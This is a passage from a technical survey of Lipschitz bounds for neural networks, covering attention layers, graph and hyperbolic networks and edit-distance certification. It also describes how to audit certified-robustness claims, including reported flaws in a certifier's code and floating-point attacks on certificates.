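| 16 | unstable | 1.027 | 1.029 |

Distance-based attention loses little performance at eight or more layers, and it trains at depths where dot-product attention fails. Dividing by the bound loses more, needing 16 layers to reach a loss that dot-product attention reaches with about four layers (1.032). However, it allows an attention branch f to be scaled to a Lipschitz constant c below 1, which makes the residual block x + f(x) bi-Lipschitz with factors 1 − c and 1 + c, and therefore invertible. The experiment limits only the attention branches, so it does not give a small bound for the whole transformer.

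### Rescaled scores on graphs

Another remedy keeps the dot product but limits the scores. Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux (2021), in *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks*, divide them by a number computed from the current input. If the query vectors are learned parameters forming a matrix Q, the scores become

QᵀX / (‖Q‖ · maxⱼ ‖xⱼ‖),

where ‖Q‖ is the Frobenius norm and the columns of X are the inputs. No score can then exceed 1 in size. For n inputs and m outputs, the layer's Euclidean constant is at most e√(m/n) + √8, which is 5.55 when m = n.

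The layer cannot select sharply among its inputs. All scores lie between −1 and 1, so no input can get more than e², or about 7.4, times the weight of another. The largest possible weight is 45 per cent among 10 inputs and 7 per cent among 100. The version for transformers is more restrictive because it divides by the norm of all the queries together. If 100 queries have equal length, the scores lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and the attention weights are nearly uniform.

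The method suits graphs better because most nodes have few neighbours. In a graph attention network (GAT), each node attends only to its neighbours, and Dasoulas and colleagues normalise each neighbourhood separately. Their bound then covers one node's output, not the whole layer. On a star with 100 leaves and no self-loops, each leaf attends only to the hub and copies it with weight 1. The layer's gain is therefore at least 10, although the bound for a leaf is 5.55. Bounding the whole layer requires an extra factor of √d, where d is the largest number of neighbourhoods any node belongs to.

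The experiments test the effect of network depth, not robustness to attacks. When a 20-layer GAT was trained on Cora, the gradients of the attention weights reached about 10⁸ without normalisation but remained stable with it. The next table shows test accuracy in per cent on two citation networks.

| Model | Cora, 15 layers | Cora, 30 layers | PubMed, 15 layers | PubMed, 30 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
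| GAT | 38.2 | 29.5 | 68.9 | 28.2 |
| GAT with residual connections | 76.1 | 63.5 | 76.2 | 63.8 |
| GAT with normalised scores | 79.4 | 69.3 | 76.4 | 67.2 |
| GAT with both | 80.2 | 69.4 | 77.3 | 68.7 |

Normalised scores keep deep networks accurate, but extra depth brings little benefit on these graphs. An ordinary two-layer GAT reaches 82.3 per cent on Cora, and the best normalised one, with five layers, reaches 83.1. Depth matters more when information has to travel further through the graph. After Dasoulas and colleagues removed the features of all unlabelled nodes, the best ordinary GAT on PubMed had four layers and reached 63.1 per cent accuracy, while the best normalised one had 15 layers and reached 73.3. PairNorm, an earlier normalisation for deep graph networks, reached 70.4 per cent on PubMed and was slightly ahead of the normalised GAT on CiteSeer, a third citation network.

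### Bounds for tokens of limited size

One can also leave attention unchanged and bound it only for tokens of limited length. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that if all n tokens have length at most R, the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most

√3 · ‖W_V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n), with A = W_KᵀW_Q/√k.

In models that generate text, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The same bound then holds with n + 1 in place of 4n + 1.

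Luo and colleagues compare this result with a 2024 bound by Xixu Hu and co-workers and a 2025 bound by Yudin and co-workers, which uses the softmax weights at the given input. The table gives the value of all three for the tokens (0, 10, −10).

| Value | Result | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Jacobian norm | 67 | at this input |
| Yudin and co-workers | 134 | at this input |
| Castin and colleagues | 625 | for any three tokens of size at most 10 |
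| Xixu Hu and co-workers | 4,800 | at this input, and slightly more in a small ball around it |

For a fixed R, Castin and colleagues' bound grows as √n, and they show that this rate is unavoidable at realistic sequence lengths. If all the other tokens attend to one token, changing that token moves every output by the same amount, so the Euclidean gain is √n.

A different bound, ‖W_V‖(1 + 3‖A‖R²)exp(2‖A‖R²), does not depend on n. With ‖W_V‖ = ‖A‖ = R = 1, it is about 29.6, which makes it the lower of the two bounds for sequences longer than 58 tokens. In trained language models, however, the quantity corresponding to ‖A‖R² is in the hundreds, so the exponential makes the bound too large to be useful.

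Castin and colleagues also measured Jacobian norms in the older language models BERT and GPT-2, on passages of up to 100 tokens. On real text, the norm usually grew like n^(1/4), so a passage 16 times as long had about twice the norm. On inputs they constructed to produce high sensitivity, it grew like √n. In the trained GPT-2, however, growth could exceed √n even on real text. They attribute this faster growth to a correlation between passage length and the size of the token vectors, which the bound accounts for through R.

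Transformers normally limit R with a normalisation step. RMSNorm, for instance, rescales every token vector to a fixed length before a learned adjustment of its entries. Castin and colleagues propose bounding normalisation and attention together by applying their theorem with R = 1. This accounts for the attention but not for the normalisation, which divides by the length of x and so has a slope of order 1/‖x‖. That slope grows without bound as x approaches zero, unless the software adds a small constant to the denominator.

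### Transformers trained under a limit

Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a whole transformer requires controlling every part. LipsFormer, a vision transformer that Qi and co-workers introduced in 2023, compares queries and keys by the angle between them, which limits the attention scores. It also replaces the usual normalisation with one that only subtracts the mean, scales down the residual branches, and starts from weights with spectral norm 1. It reached 82.7 per cent accuracy on ImageNet without the usual learning-rate warm-up.

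Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, note that LipsFormer does not constrain its weights after the start of training. They add that its published code may have no finite Lipschitz bound, because it sets the small constant ε in the query and key normalisation to zero. The function v/√(‖v‖² + ε) has a slope of 1/√ε at v = 0, which becomes infinite as ε goes to zero.

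Their own method constrains the weight matrices throughout training. It relies on Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a spectral norm no larger than the learning rate η. With Muon, ordinary weight decay becomes a hard limit. If ‖W‖ is at most 1/λ, then shrinking W by the factor 1 − λη and adding an update of norm η gives a norm of at most

(1 − λη)/λ + η = 1/λ.

AdamW, the more common optimiser, offers no such guarantee, because nothing limits the spectral norm of its updates.

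A second technique, spectral soft cap, mainly shrinks large singular values. It replaces each singular value s with t = s − αs³, then replaces t with t + αt³. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 falls by 2.7 per cent and one of 0.1 by 0.0003 per cent. Choosing α to offset the largest possible Muon update keeps every singular value below the limit without computing a singular value decomposition.

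The network also uses a modified attention layer and residual connections that average a block's input with the branch's output. If the branch is 1-Lipschitz, so is the average, whereas an ordinary residual sum has a Lipschitz bound of 2. The network does not use layer normalisation. Newhouse and colleagues report the following results for predicting the next token.

| Training text and model | Lipschitz bound | Validation accuracy (%) |
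|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare, 2 million parameters | below 2 | 60 |
| Internet text, 145 million parameters | below 10 | 21.2 |
| Internet text, 145 million parameters | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.4 |
| Internet text, ordinary transformer | none | 39.4 |

The constrained transformer matched the ordinary one only with a Lipschitz bound too large to give a meaningful guarantee. Constraining the weights may still be useful, since the largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues plausibly conclude that their model operates far from the worst case, but small activations on typical text do not limit its response to unusual text.

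These bounds use the root mean square of a vector's entries instead of its Euclidean length. An image classifier in the same paper had a bound of 15.2 on this measure and 45 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. With 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, this corresponds to a Euclidean bound of 15.2 · √(10/3072), or about 0.87. An ordinary network with the same accuracy had a bound of 7,618.8, about 435 in Euclidean terms, and lost accuracy much faster under attack.

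In work from 2026, transformers still trail convolutional networks in certified robustness. Hu and colleagues left attention out of LipNeXt because attention's Lipschitz constant is hard to control, but kept other design ideas from transformers. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Counting edits to a text

A bound on changes to token vectors is of little use for measuring changes to a text. Words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, and inserting one word shifts all the later ones, so subtracting the old sequence from the new compares unrelated words. Edit distance avoids both problems by counting the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another.

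With this distance, the Lipschitz constant is the largest output change that a single edit can cause, because k edits are a chain of k single ones. If the difference between the top score and any other has Lipschitz constant L, and the top score leads by a margin of M, then k edits cannot change the predicted class whenever kL is less than M. For example, with M = 2.5 and L = 1, the prediction is certified against any two edits.

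Convolutions suit edit distance because a sliding filter gives the same output for a group of characters wherever the group appears. If a filter covers three characters, an insertion creates three new groups, breaks up at most two old ones and leaves the rest unchanged apart from their position. Summing over positions removes the effect of the shift. If every group's output has norm at most B, one insertion changes the sum by at most 5B. In an attention layer, by contrast, one new token can change the weights at every position.

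LipsLev (Abad Rocamora et al., 2025) bounds the Lipschitz constant of each layer of a convolutional text classifier with respect to edit distance. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, describes how LipsLev divides each layer by its constant, so that the whole classifier is 1-Lipschitz and one forward pass gives the certified number of edits. On AG News, a set of news articles in four topics, it certified 38.8 per cent of test articles as correct under any single edit and 13.9 per cent under any two. These guarantees are modest, since guessing among four topics gives 25 per cent without any edits, but they are about four orders of magnitude faster to compute than those of earlier verification methods, which could hardly handle insertions and deletions.

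### Signals on a deformed surface

Some data, such as temperatures on the Earth, are defined at points on a curved surface. A manifold neural network processes them with filters built from the Laplace–Beltrami operator, the smooth counterpart of a graph's Laplacian. As in a graph filter, a factor h(λ) scales the part of the signal with eigenvalue λ, so on a fixed surface the filter's Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute value of h.

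The surface may also deform. On a circle of radius 1, a wave with k peaks has eigenvalue k². Stretching the circle by 1 per cent divides every eigenvalue by 1.0201. This hardly matters for k = 1, but for k = 100 the eigenvalue falls from 10,000 to 9,803, almost to the original eigenvalue for k = 99, which was 9,801. A filter that sharply separates the k = 99 and k = 100 waves would respond quite differently after the stretch.

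Zhiyang Wang, Luana Ruiz and Alejandro Ribeiro proved that the output changes at most in proportion to the size of a small, smooth deformation if h flattens out at high eigenvalues, as Gama and colleagues require for graphs, and is nearly constant within each group of closely spaced eigenvalues. A surface has infinitely many eigenvalues, so the individual errors could add up without limit if the eigenvalues were not grouped. As with graphs, these conditions cause a loss of fine detail that activations only partly recover. The result is more useful for choosing filters than for certificates.

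### Hyperbolic networks

In hyperbolic space, the circumference of a circle grows exponentially with its radius, which leaves room for the many branches of a tree. Networks often represent hierarchies there, using the Poincaré ball, a model of the space inside an ordinary ball of radius 1. At a point x, a tiny Euclidean step corresponds to a hyperbolic distance

2/(1 − ‖x‖²)

times as long. The factor is 2 at the centre, about 100 at ‖x‖ = 0.99 and about 1,000 at 0.999. The map from Euclidean coordinates to hyperbolic points therefore has no finite constant on the whole ball, but on a smaller ball of radius r its constant is at most 2/(1 − r²).

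A common way to map an ordinary feature vector v into the Poincaré ball is to send it to the point tanh(‖v‖)v/‖v‖. For vectors up to length ρ, the Lipschitz constant of this map is sinh(2ρ)/ρ, which is about 3.6 at ρ = 1 and about 2,200 at ρ = 5. In 2022, Guo and co-workers proposed clipping long feature vectors first, mainly to prevent gradients from vanishing near the boundary. Clipping is 1-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance, so clipping to length 1 and then applying the map has a Lipschitz constant of at most about 3.6.

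Linear layers in hyperbolic space usually map a point to the tangent space at the origin, multiply by W and map back. With W = 2I, this layer has no finite Lipschitz constant, because two points at hyperbolic distance r from the origin and separated by a small angle end up 2·cosh(r) times as far apart. That factor is 3.1 at r = 1 and 148 at r = 5.

If the spectral norm of W is at most 1, the layer is 1-Lipschitz in hyperbolic distance. W then doesn't lengthen steps in the flat space or move points away from the centre, so the map back stretches sideways steps no more than it would without W. The same argument applies to ReLU in the flat space. Orthogonal or normalised weights therefore work here too. However, exceeding the limit slightly is much more serious than in an ordinary network, where a spectral norm of 2 only doubles the bound.

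### Stability in the maximum norm

Sometimes only the distance is non-Euclidean. Jafarpour, Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo (2021) use the maximum norm to analyse implicit networks, which have no fixed number of layers. For an input u, such a network solves

x = φ(Ax + Bu + b)

for the hidden values x, where φ is an activation with slopes between 0 and 1, and computes the output from x. If A is too large, there may be no solution, or several.

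A simple test for exactly one solution is that every row of absolute entries in A sums to less than 1. This is stricter than necessary, because it treats a negative entry on the diagonal as harmful, although such an entry damps changes. Their test keeps the sign of the diagonal entries and requires only

μ = maxᵢ (aᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ |aᵢⱼ|) < 1.

The matrix with rows (−2, 1) and (2, −1.5) fails the simple test, with absolute row sums of 3 and 3.5, but its μ is 0.5.

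The same number gives a Lipschitz bound. Suppose the input changes by Δu and hidden unit i changes most, by an amount m. The other units can change unit i by at most m times the sum of the absolute off-diagonal entries in its row, and the input can change it by at most ‖B‖·‖Δu‖, both in the maximum norm. If the activation has slope 1, moving the terms in m to the left-hand side, including the unit's effect on itself, gives m(1 − μ) ≤ ‖B‖·‖Δu‖. Smaller slopes only reduce m. The Lipschitz constant of the hidden values is therefore at most ‖B‖/(1 − μ), which is 2‖B‖ in the example.

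In Euclidean distance, the corresponding test requires computing the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2. The maximum-norm test needs only additions, and the matrices that pass it form a region with flat sides, which makes the condition easier to maintain during training. The bound also applies directly to attacks that may change every pixel by a fixed amount, without the √n factor needed to convert from Euclidean distance. Jafarpour and co-workers used the bound as a penalty on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and reported that implicit networks with smaller bounds were more robust.

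## Checking whether a claimed bound holds

A stated Lipschitz constant can be wrong, or correct but too large to be useful. Checking one involves writing down what the claim covers, recomputing the bound for every operation in the network, and then searching for inputs that violate it. A search can disprove a bound but not prove it, so any guarantee depends on the recomputation.

### What the claim covers

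A claimed Lipschitz bound needs a distance for inputs, a distance for outputs, the input region where the bound holds, and a list of what may change. If the constant holds only within 0.5 of an input, it cannot support a certified radius above 0.5. For a graph, the list must specify whether edges can change or only node features.

Preprocessing is easy to overlook. Image pipelines often divide each colour channel by its standard deviation. Dividing by a standard deviation of 0.25 multiplies every change by 4, so a network that is 1-Lipschitz in the processed pixels can have a Lipschitz constant of 4 in the original pixels.

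A check also has to establish whether the constant refers to the class scores or to the probabilities that softmax computes from them. Luo and colleagues prove that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of ½ in the Euclidean norm, so dividing a margin between scores by a bound for probabilities can wrongly double the certified radius.

### Every operation counts

A valid product bound includes a factor for every operation between input and output, not just for the weight matrices. The table gives Euclidean factors for some operations that are easy to miss. Here γ is a learned scale, v a stored variance, and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero.

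| Operation | Factor |
|---|---|
| Residual sum x + g(x) | at most 1 + Lip(g) |
| Joining the outputs of two branches with constants a and b | at most √(a² + b²) |
| 2 × 2 max pooling without overlap | 1 |
| 3 × 3 max pooling that moves two pixels at a time | 2 |
| Batch normalisation at test time | largest \|γ\|/√(v + ε) of any channel |
| Layer normalisation, before its learned scale | 1/√ε |

When pooling windows overlap, a change to one input can affect several outputs. If a 3 × 3 window moves two pixels at a time, one pixel can lie in four windows. If that pixel has the largest value in all four, raising it by t raises four outputs by t, a change of Euclidean length 2t.

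Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by √(variance + ε). With the common setting ε = 10⁻⁵, its gain is about 1 at a variance of 1 but 316 at a variance of 0. Typical inputs seldom have a variance near 0, so measurements on test data can miss this high gain. Batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed number at test time, but a channel with a learned scale γ = 1 and a stored variance of 0.0001 still has a gain of about 95.

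Published constants can also be wrong. Earlier papers gave a Lipschitz constant of 1 for both softmax and the sigmoid, and Luo and colleagues correct these values to ½ and ¼. The old values only made bounds looser, but a value that was too low would invalidate every certificate based on it.

### Searching for a violation

One way to disprove a claimed Lipschitz constant L is to maximise the Jacobian norm over the input region by gradient ascent. If the norm exceeds L at some point inside the region, some pair of inputs near that point violates the bound. Luo and colleagues check their constants for activation functions this way, using automatic differentiation and the Adam optimiser.

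The method works poorly for ReLU networks because their Jacobian is constant within each linear region, so its norm has zero gradient almost everywhere. In the earlier two-unit example, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁) + 3·ReLU(x₂), a search starting at (1, −1) stays at a norm of 2, while the exact Lipschitz constant is √13, or about 3.61.

For these networks, a better check is to maximise the ratio of output change to input change over both points, which can lie in different regions. With the points (1, −1) and (3, 2), the ratio is 2.77, and moving the second point further along the same line brings it close to 3.61. The search can still stop at a local maximum, so it needs many starting points. It should also use 64-bit numbers and keep the two points far enough apart that rounding errors do not dominate the ratio.

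One can also attack a classifier's certified predictions directly, by searching within the certified radius for an input that changes the prediction. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, took 200 gradient steps from each of five starting points inside the certified radius of each image and rounded every candidate to valid 8-bit pixel values. Murray then used exact arithmetic to confirm the distance and the certificate for each successful attack. One confirmed success disproves a certificate, although the fault may lie in the code or the margin formula rather than the Lipschitz constant.

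The largest ratio or Jacobian norm found is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant and should be reported with the upper bound. Xu and Sivaranjani's method can bound any set of consecutive layers, so comparing the two bounds for parts of the network can show where the gap between them arises.

One can also measure the gap by counting predictions. For a CIFAR-10 network at radius 0.141, Murray's certifier certified 46.1 per cent of test images under exact arithmetic, and attacks changed the prediction for 33.4 per cent. The other 20.5 per cent remain undecided, since a tighter bound might certify them or a stronger attack might change their predictions.

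### Disturbing a neighbour's features

For a graph network, the search must also change the features of a node's neighbours, whose effects JacoLip's penalty leaves out. Suppose a node averages its own feature with those of nine neighbours. Changing only its own feature gives a gain of 0.1. Changing all ten features by the same amount gives a gain of 1/√10, or about 0.32, which is the exact Lipschitz constant for that node's output.

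A more demanding test holds the node's own features fixed and uses gradient ascent on the features of all other nodes to maximise the change in its output. In a network with L message-passing layers, nodes more than L steps away should have no effect. If changing their features does alter the output, another operation links the nodes, such as a normalisation over all nodes, and the bound must include it. If the claim covers the outputs of all nodes together, the test should also perturb the best-connected node, because a change there reaches the most neighbours.

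### Norms that are too low

Power iteration underestimates a layer's spectral norm if it stops too early, and the errors multiply across layers. For the matrix diag(1, 0.9), power iteration started at (0.1, 1) first estimates the norm as 0.90 instead of 1. If ten layers have this same error, the product of their estimates is 0.35 instead of 1, which makes the certified radius about 2.8 times too large. The product is still only 0.55 after ten more rounds, but reaches 0.98 after 20. For an audit, the upper bounds from Gram iteration are safer.

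Coding errors can make the result much worse. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three exploitable flaws in the reference code for GloRo, a training method that adds an "abstain" class.

The first flaw is in power iteration, where the code should rescale the vector to length 1 after each round. To avoid dividing by zero, it instead divides by the length plus 10⁻⁹. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, a round produces a vector of length 10⁻¹⁰. Dividing by 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ gives a length of about 0.09 instead of 1, and further rounds shrink it again. The code's final value for the norm was about 6 per cent too low.

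To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST classifier with 98.45 per cent accuracy. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. For the modified network, GloRo's code reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42 per cent at radius 1.58. But attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified images, so at most about 13 per cent of the 10,000 test images were robust.

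The second flaw is that when the code looks for the predicted class's strongest competitor, it should exclude only the predicted class but also excludes any class tied with it. If all scores are equal, no competitor remains and the code certifies the prediction at any radius, even though the input lies on a decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find such inputs for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks.

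The third flaw is numerical. For a toy network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the code rounded the Lipschitz constant to zero and so certified every output at every radius.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks a proof of the code's correctness. The replacement uses Gram iteration and exact fractions. On an MNIST network trained with GloRo, it certified 95.74 per cent of test images at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76 per cent for the original code. Attacks showed that no certifier could have exceeded this result by more than 1.72 percentage points. The original code was therefore nearly right on this normally trained network. It is still unsafe for weights from an untrusted source.

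Computing the bounds for a CIFAR-10 network with exact fractions took 19 hours. Murray later ran the main multiplications of Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and added a proven limit on the rounding error. This gave almost identical bounds for the same network in about 20 seconds, on a newer laptop.

### Rounding in the network

The Dafny proof assumes that the network itself computes exactly, but real networks round almost every result. Murray points out that a network with rounding is not a Lipschitz function, because its output can jump by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are.

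For example, the function (x + 10⁶) − 10⁶ equals x in exact arithmetic, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. In float32 (32-bit) arithmetic, numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so the result is always a multiple of 0.0625. The result is 0 at x = 0.03125 but 0.0625 at the next larger float32 number, which is about 4 billionths higher. The ratio of output change to input change is then about 17 million.

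Murray used this effect to attack the verified certifier. The attack adds 10⁶ to every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancels the addition in the output layer. These offsets do not affect the Lipschitz bound, and test accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. The certifier still certified 9,549 test images at radius 0.3, but for 24 of them Murray found an image within that radius that the float32 network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10.

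The same search found no false certificates for test images on the unaltered networks. A separate search found false certificates for other inputs, but only at radii of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ or less. Rounding is therefore a small risk for ordinary float32 networks from a trusted source.

Rounding errors in the certifier can also inflate the radius it computes. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) demonstrates successful attacks inside the certified radii of linear models and of a neural network. The proposed defence is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with lower and upper limits and always rounds them outwards.

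To account for rounding in the network, Murray's certifier requires

margin > Lε + E₀ + E₁,

where ε is the radius to certify, L is the Lipschitz bound for the difference between two scores, and E₀ and E₁ limit the rounding error in the margin at the input itself and anywhere within the radius. The limits build up layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the existing error by roughly its spectral norm and adds new error, which grows with the layer's width and the size of the values entering it. The certifier also checks that no value becomes too large for the number format.

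The table shows the share of test images or records that Murray certified. The last column uses measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network to tighten the limits. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, and HIGGS contains measurements of particle collisions.

| Network | Radius | Exact arithmetic assumed (%) | Float32, worst case (%) | Float32, with measurements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
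| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.2 | 85.0 | 85.7 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because rounding error grows with the length of the input vector, while the term Lε depends on the radius. The CIFAR-10 and EMNIST networks have the same hidden layers, but the average input was about 207 times as long as the radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for EMNIST.

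With 16-bit numbers (float16), the check certified nothing on any network because the error limits were too large. This result does not show that the networks were unstable. Graphics processors often multiply 16-bit numbers but add the results in 32 bits for greater accuracy, a case Murray's analysis does not yet cover. Until an analysis does, certificates for networks that run in 16-bit arithmetic, as LipNeXt does in training, are safest if the network makes its final predictions in float32.

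The software must also round the way the analysis assumes. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces the tiniest float32 numbers with zero, which requires slightly larger error limits. The Python program that applies Murray's machine-checked proofs is not itself machine-checked.

### Correct but useless bounds

A certified radius close to zero may cover no real input other than the one being certified. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, two different 8-bit images are at least 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart, so a smaller radius covers no other valid image.

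Accuracy that collapses as the Lipschitz constant falls is another warning sign. With a constant of 0, every prediction can be certified at any radius, but with ten equally common classes only 10 per cent of predictions are correct. The share of certified predictions can therefore be misleading by itself. In Murray's HIGGS network, 82.9 per cent of predictions are certified under exact arithmetic, but 71.9 per cent are correct and 62.7 per cent are both correct and certified.

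The third sign is an upper bound orders of magnitude above the lower bound. On Murray's networks, replacing spectral norms with quick estimates such as the Frobenius norm would raise the product bound by a factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ and leave nothing certified. A tighter method may recover a useful guarantee without retraining if the lower bound is small. If the lower bound is already too large for the margins, a better calculation of the global constant will not help, and the options are a local bound or a retrained network.
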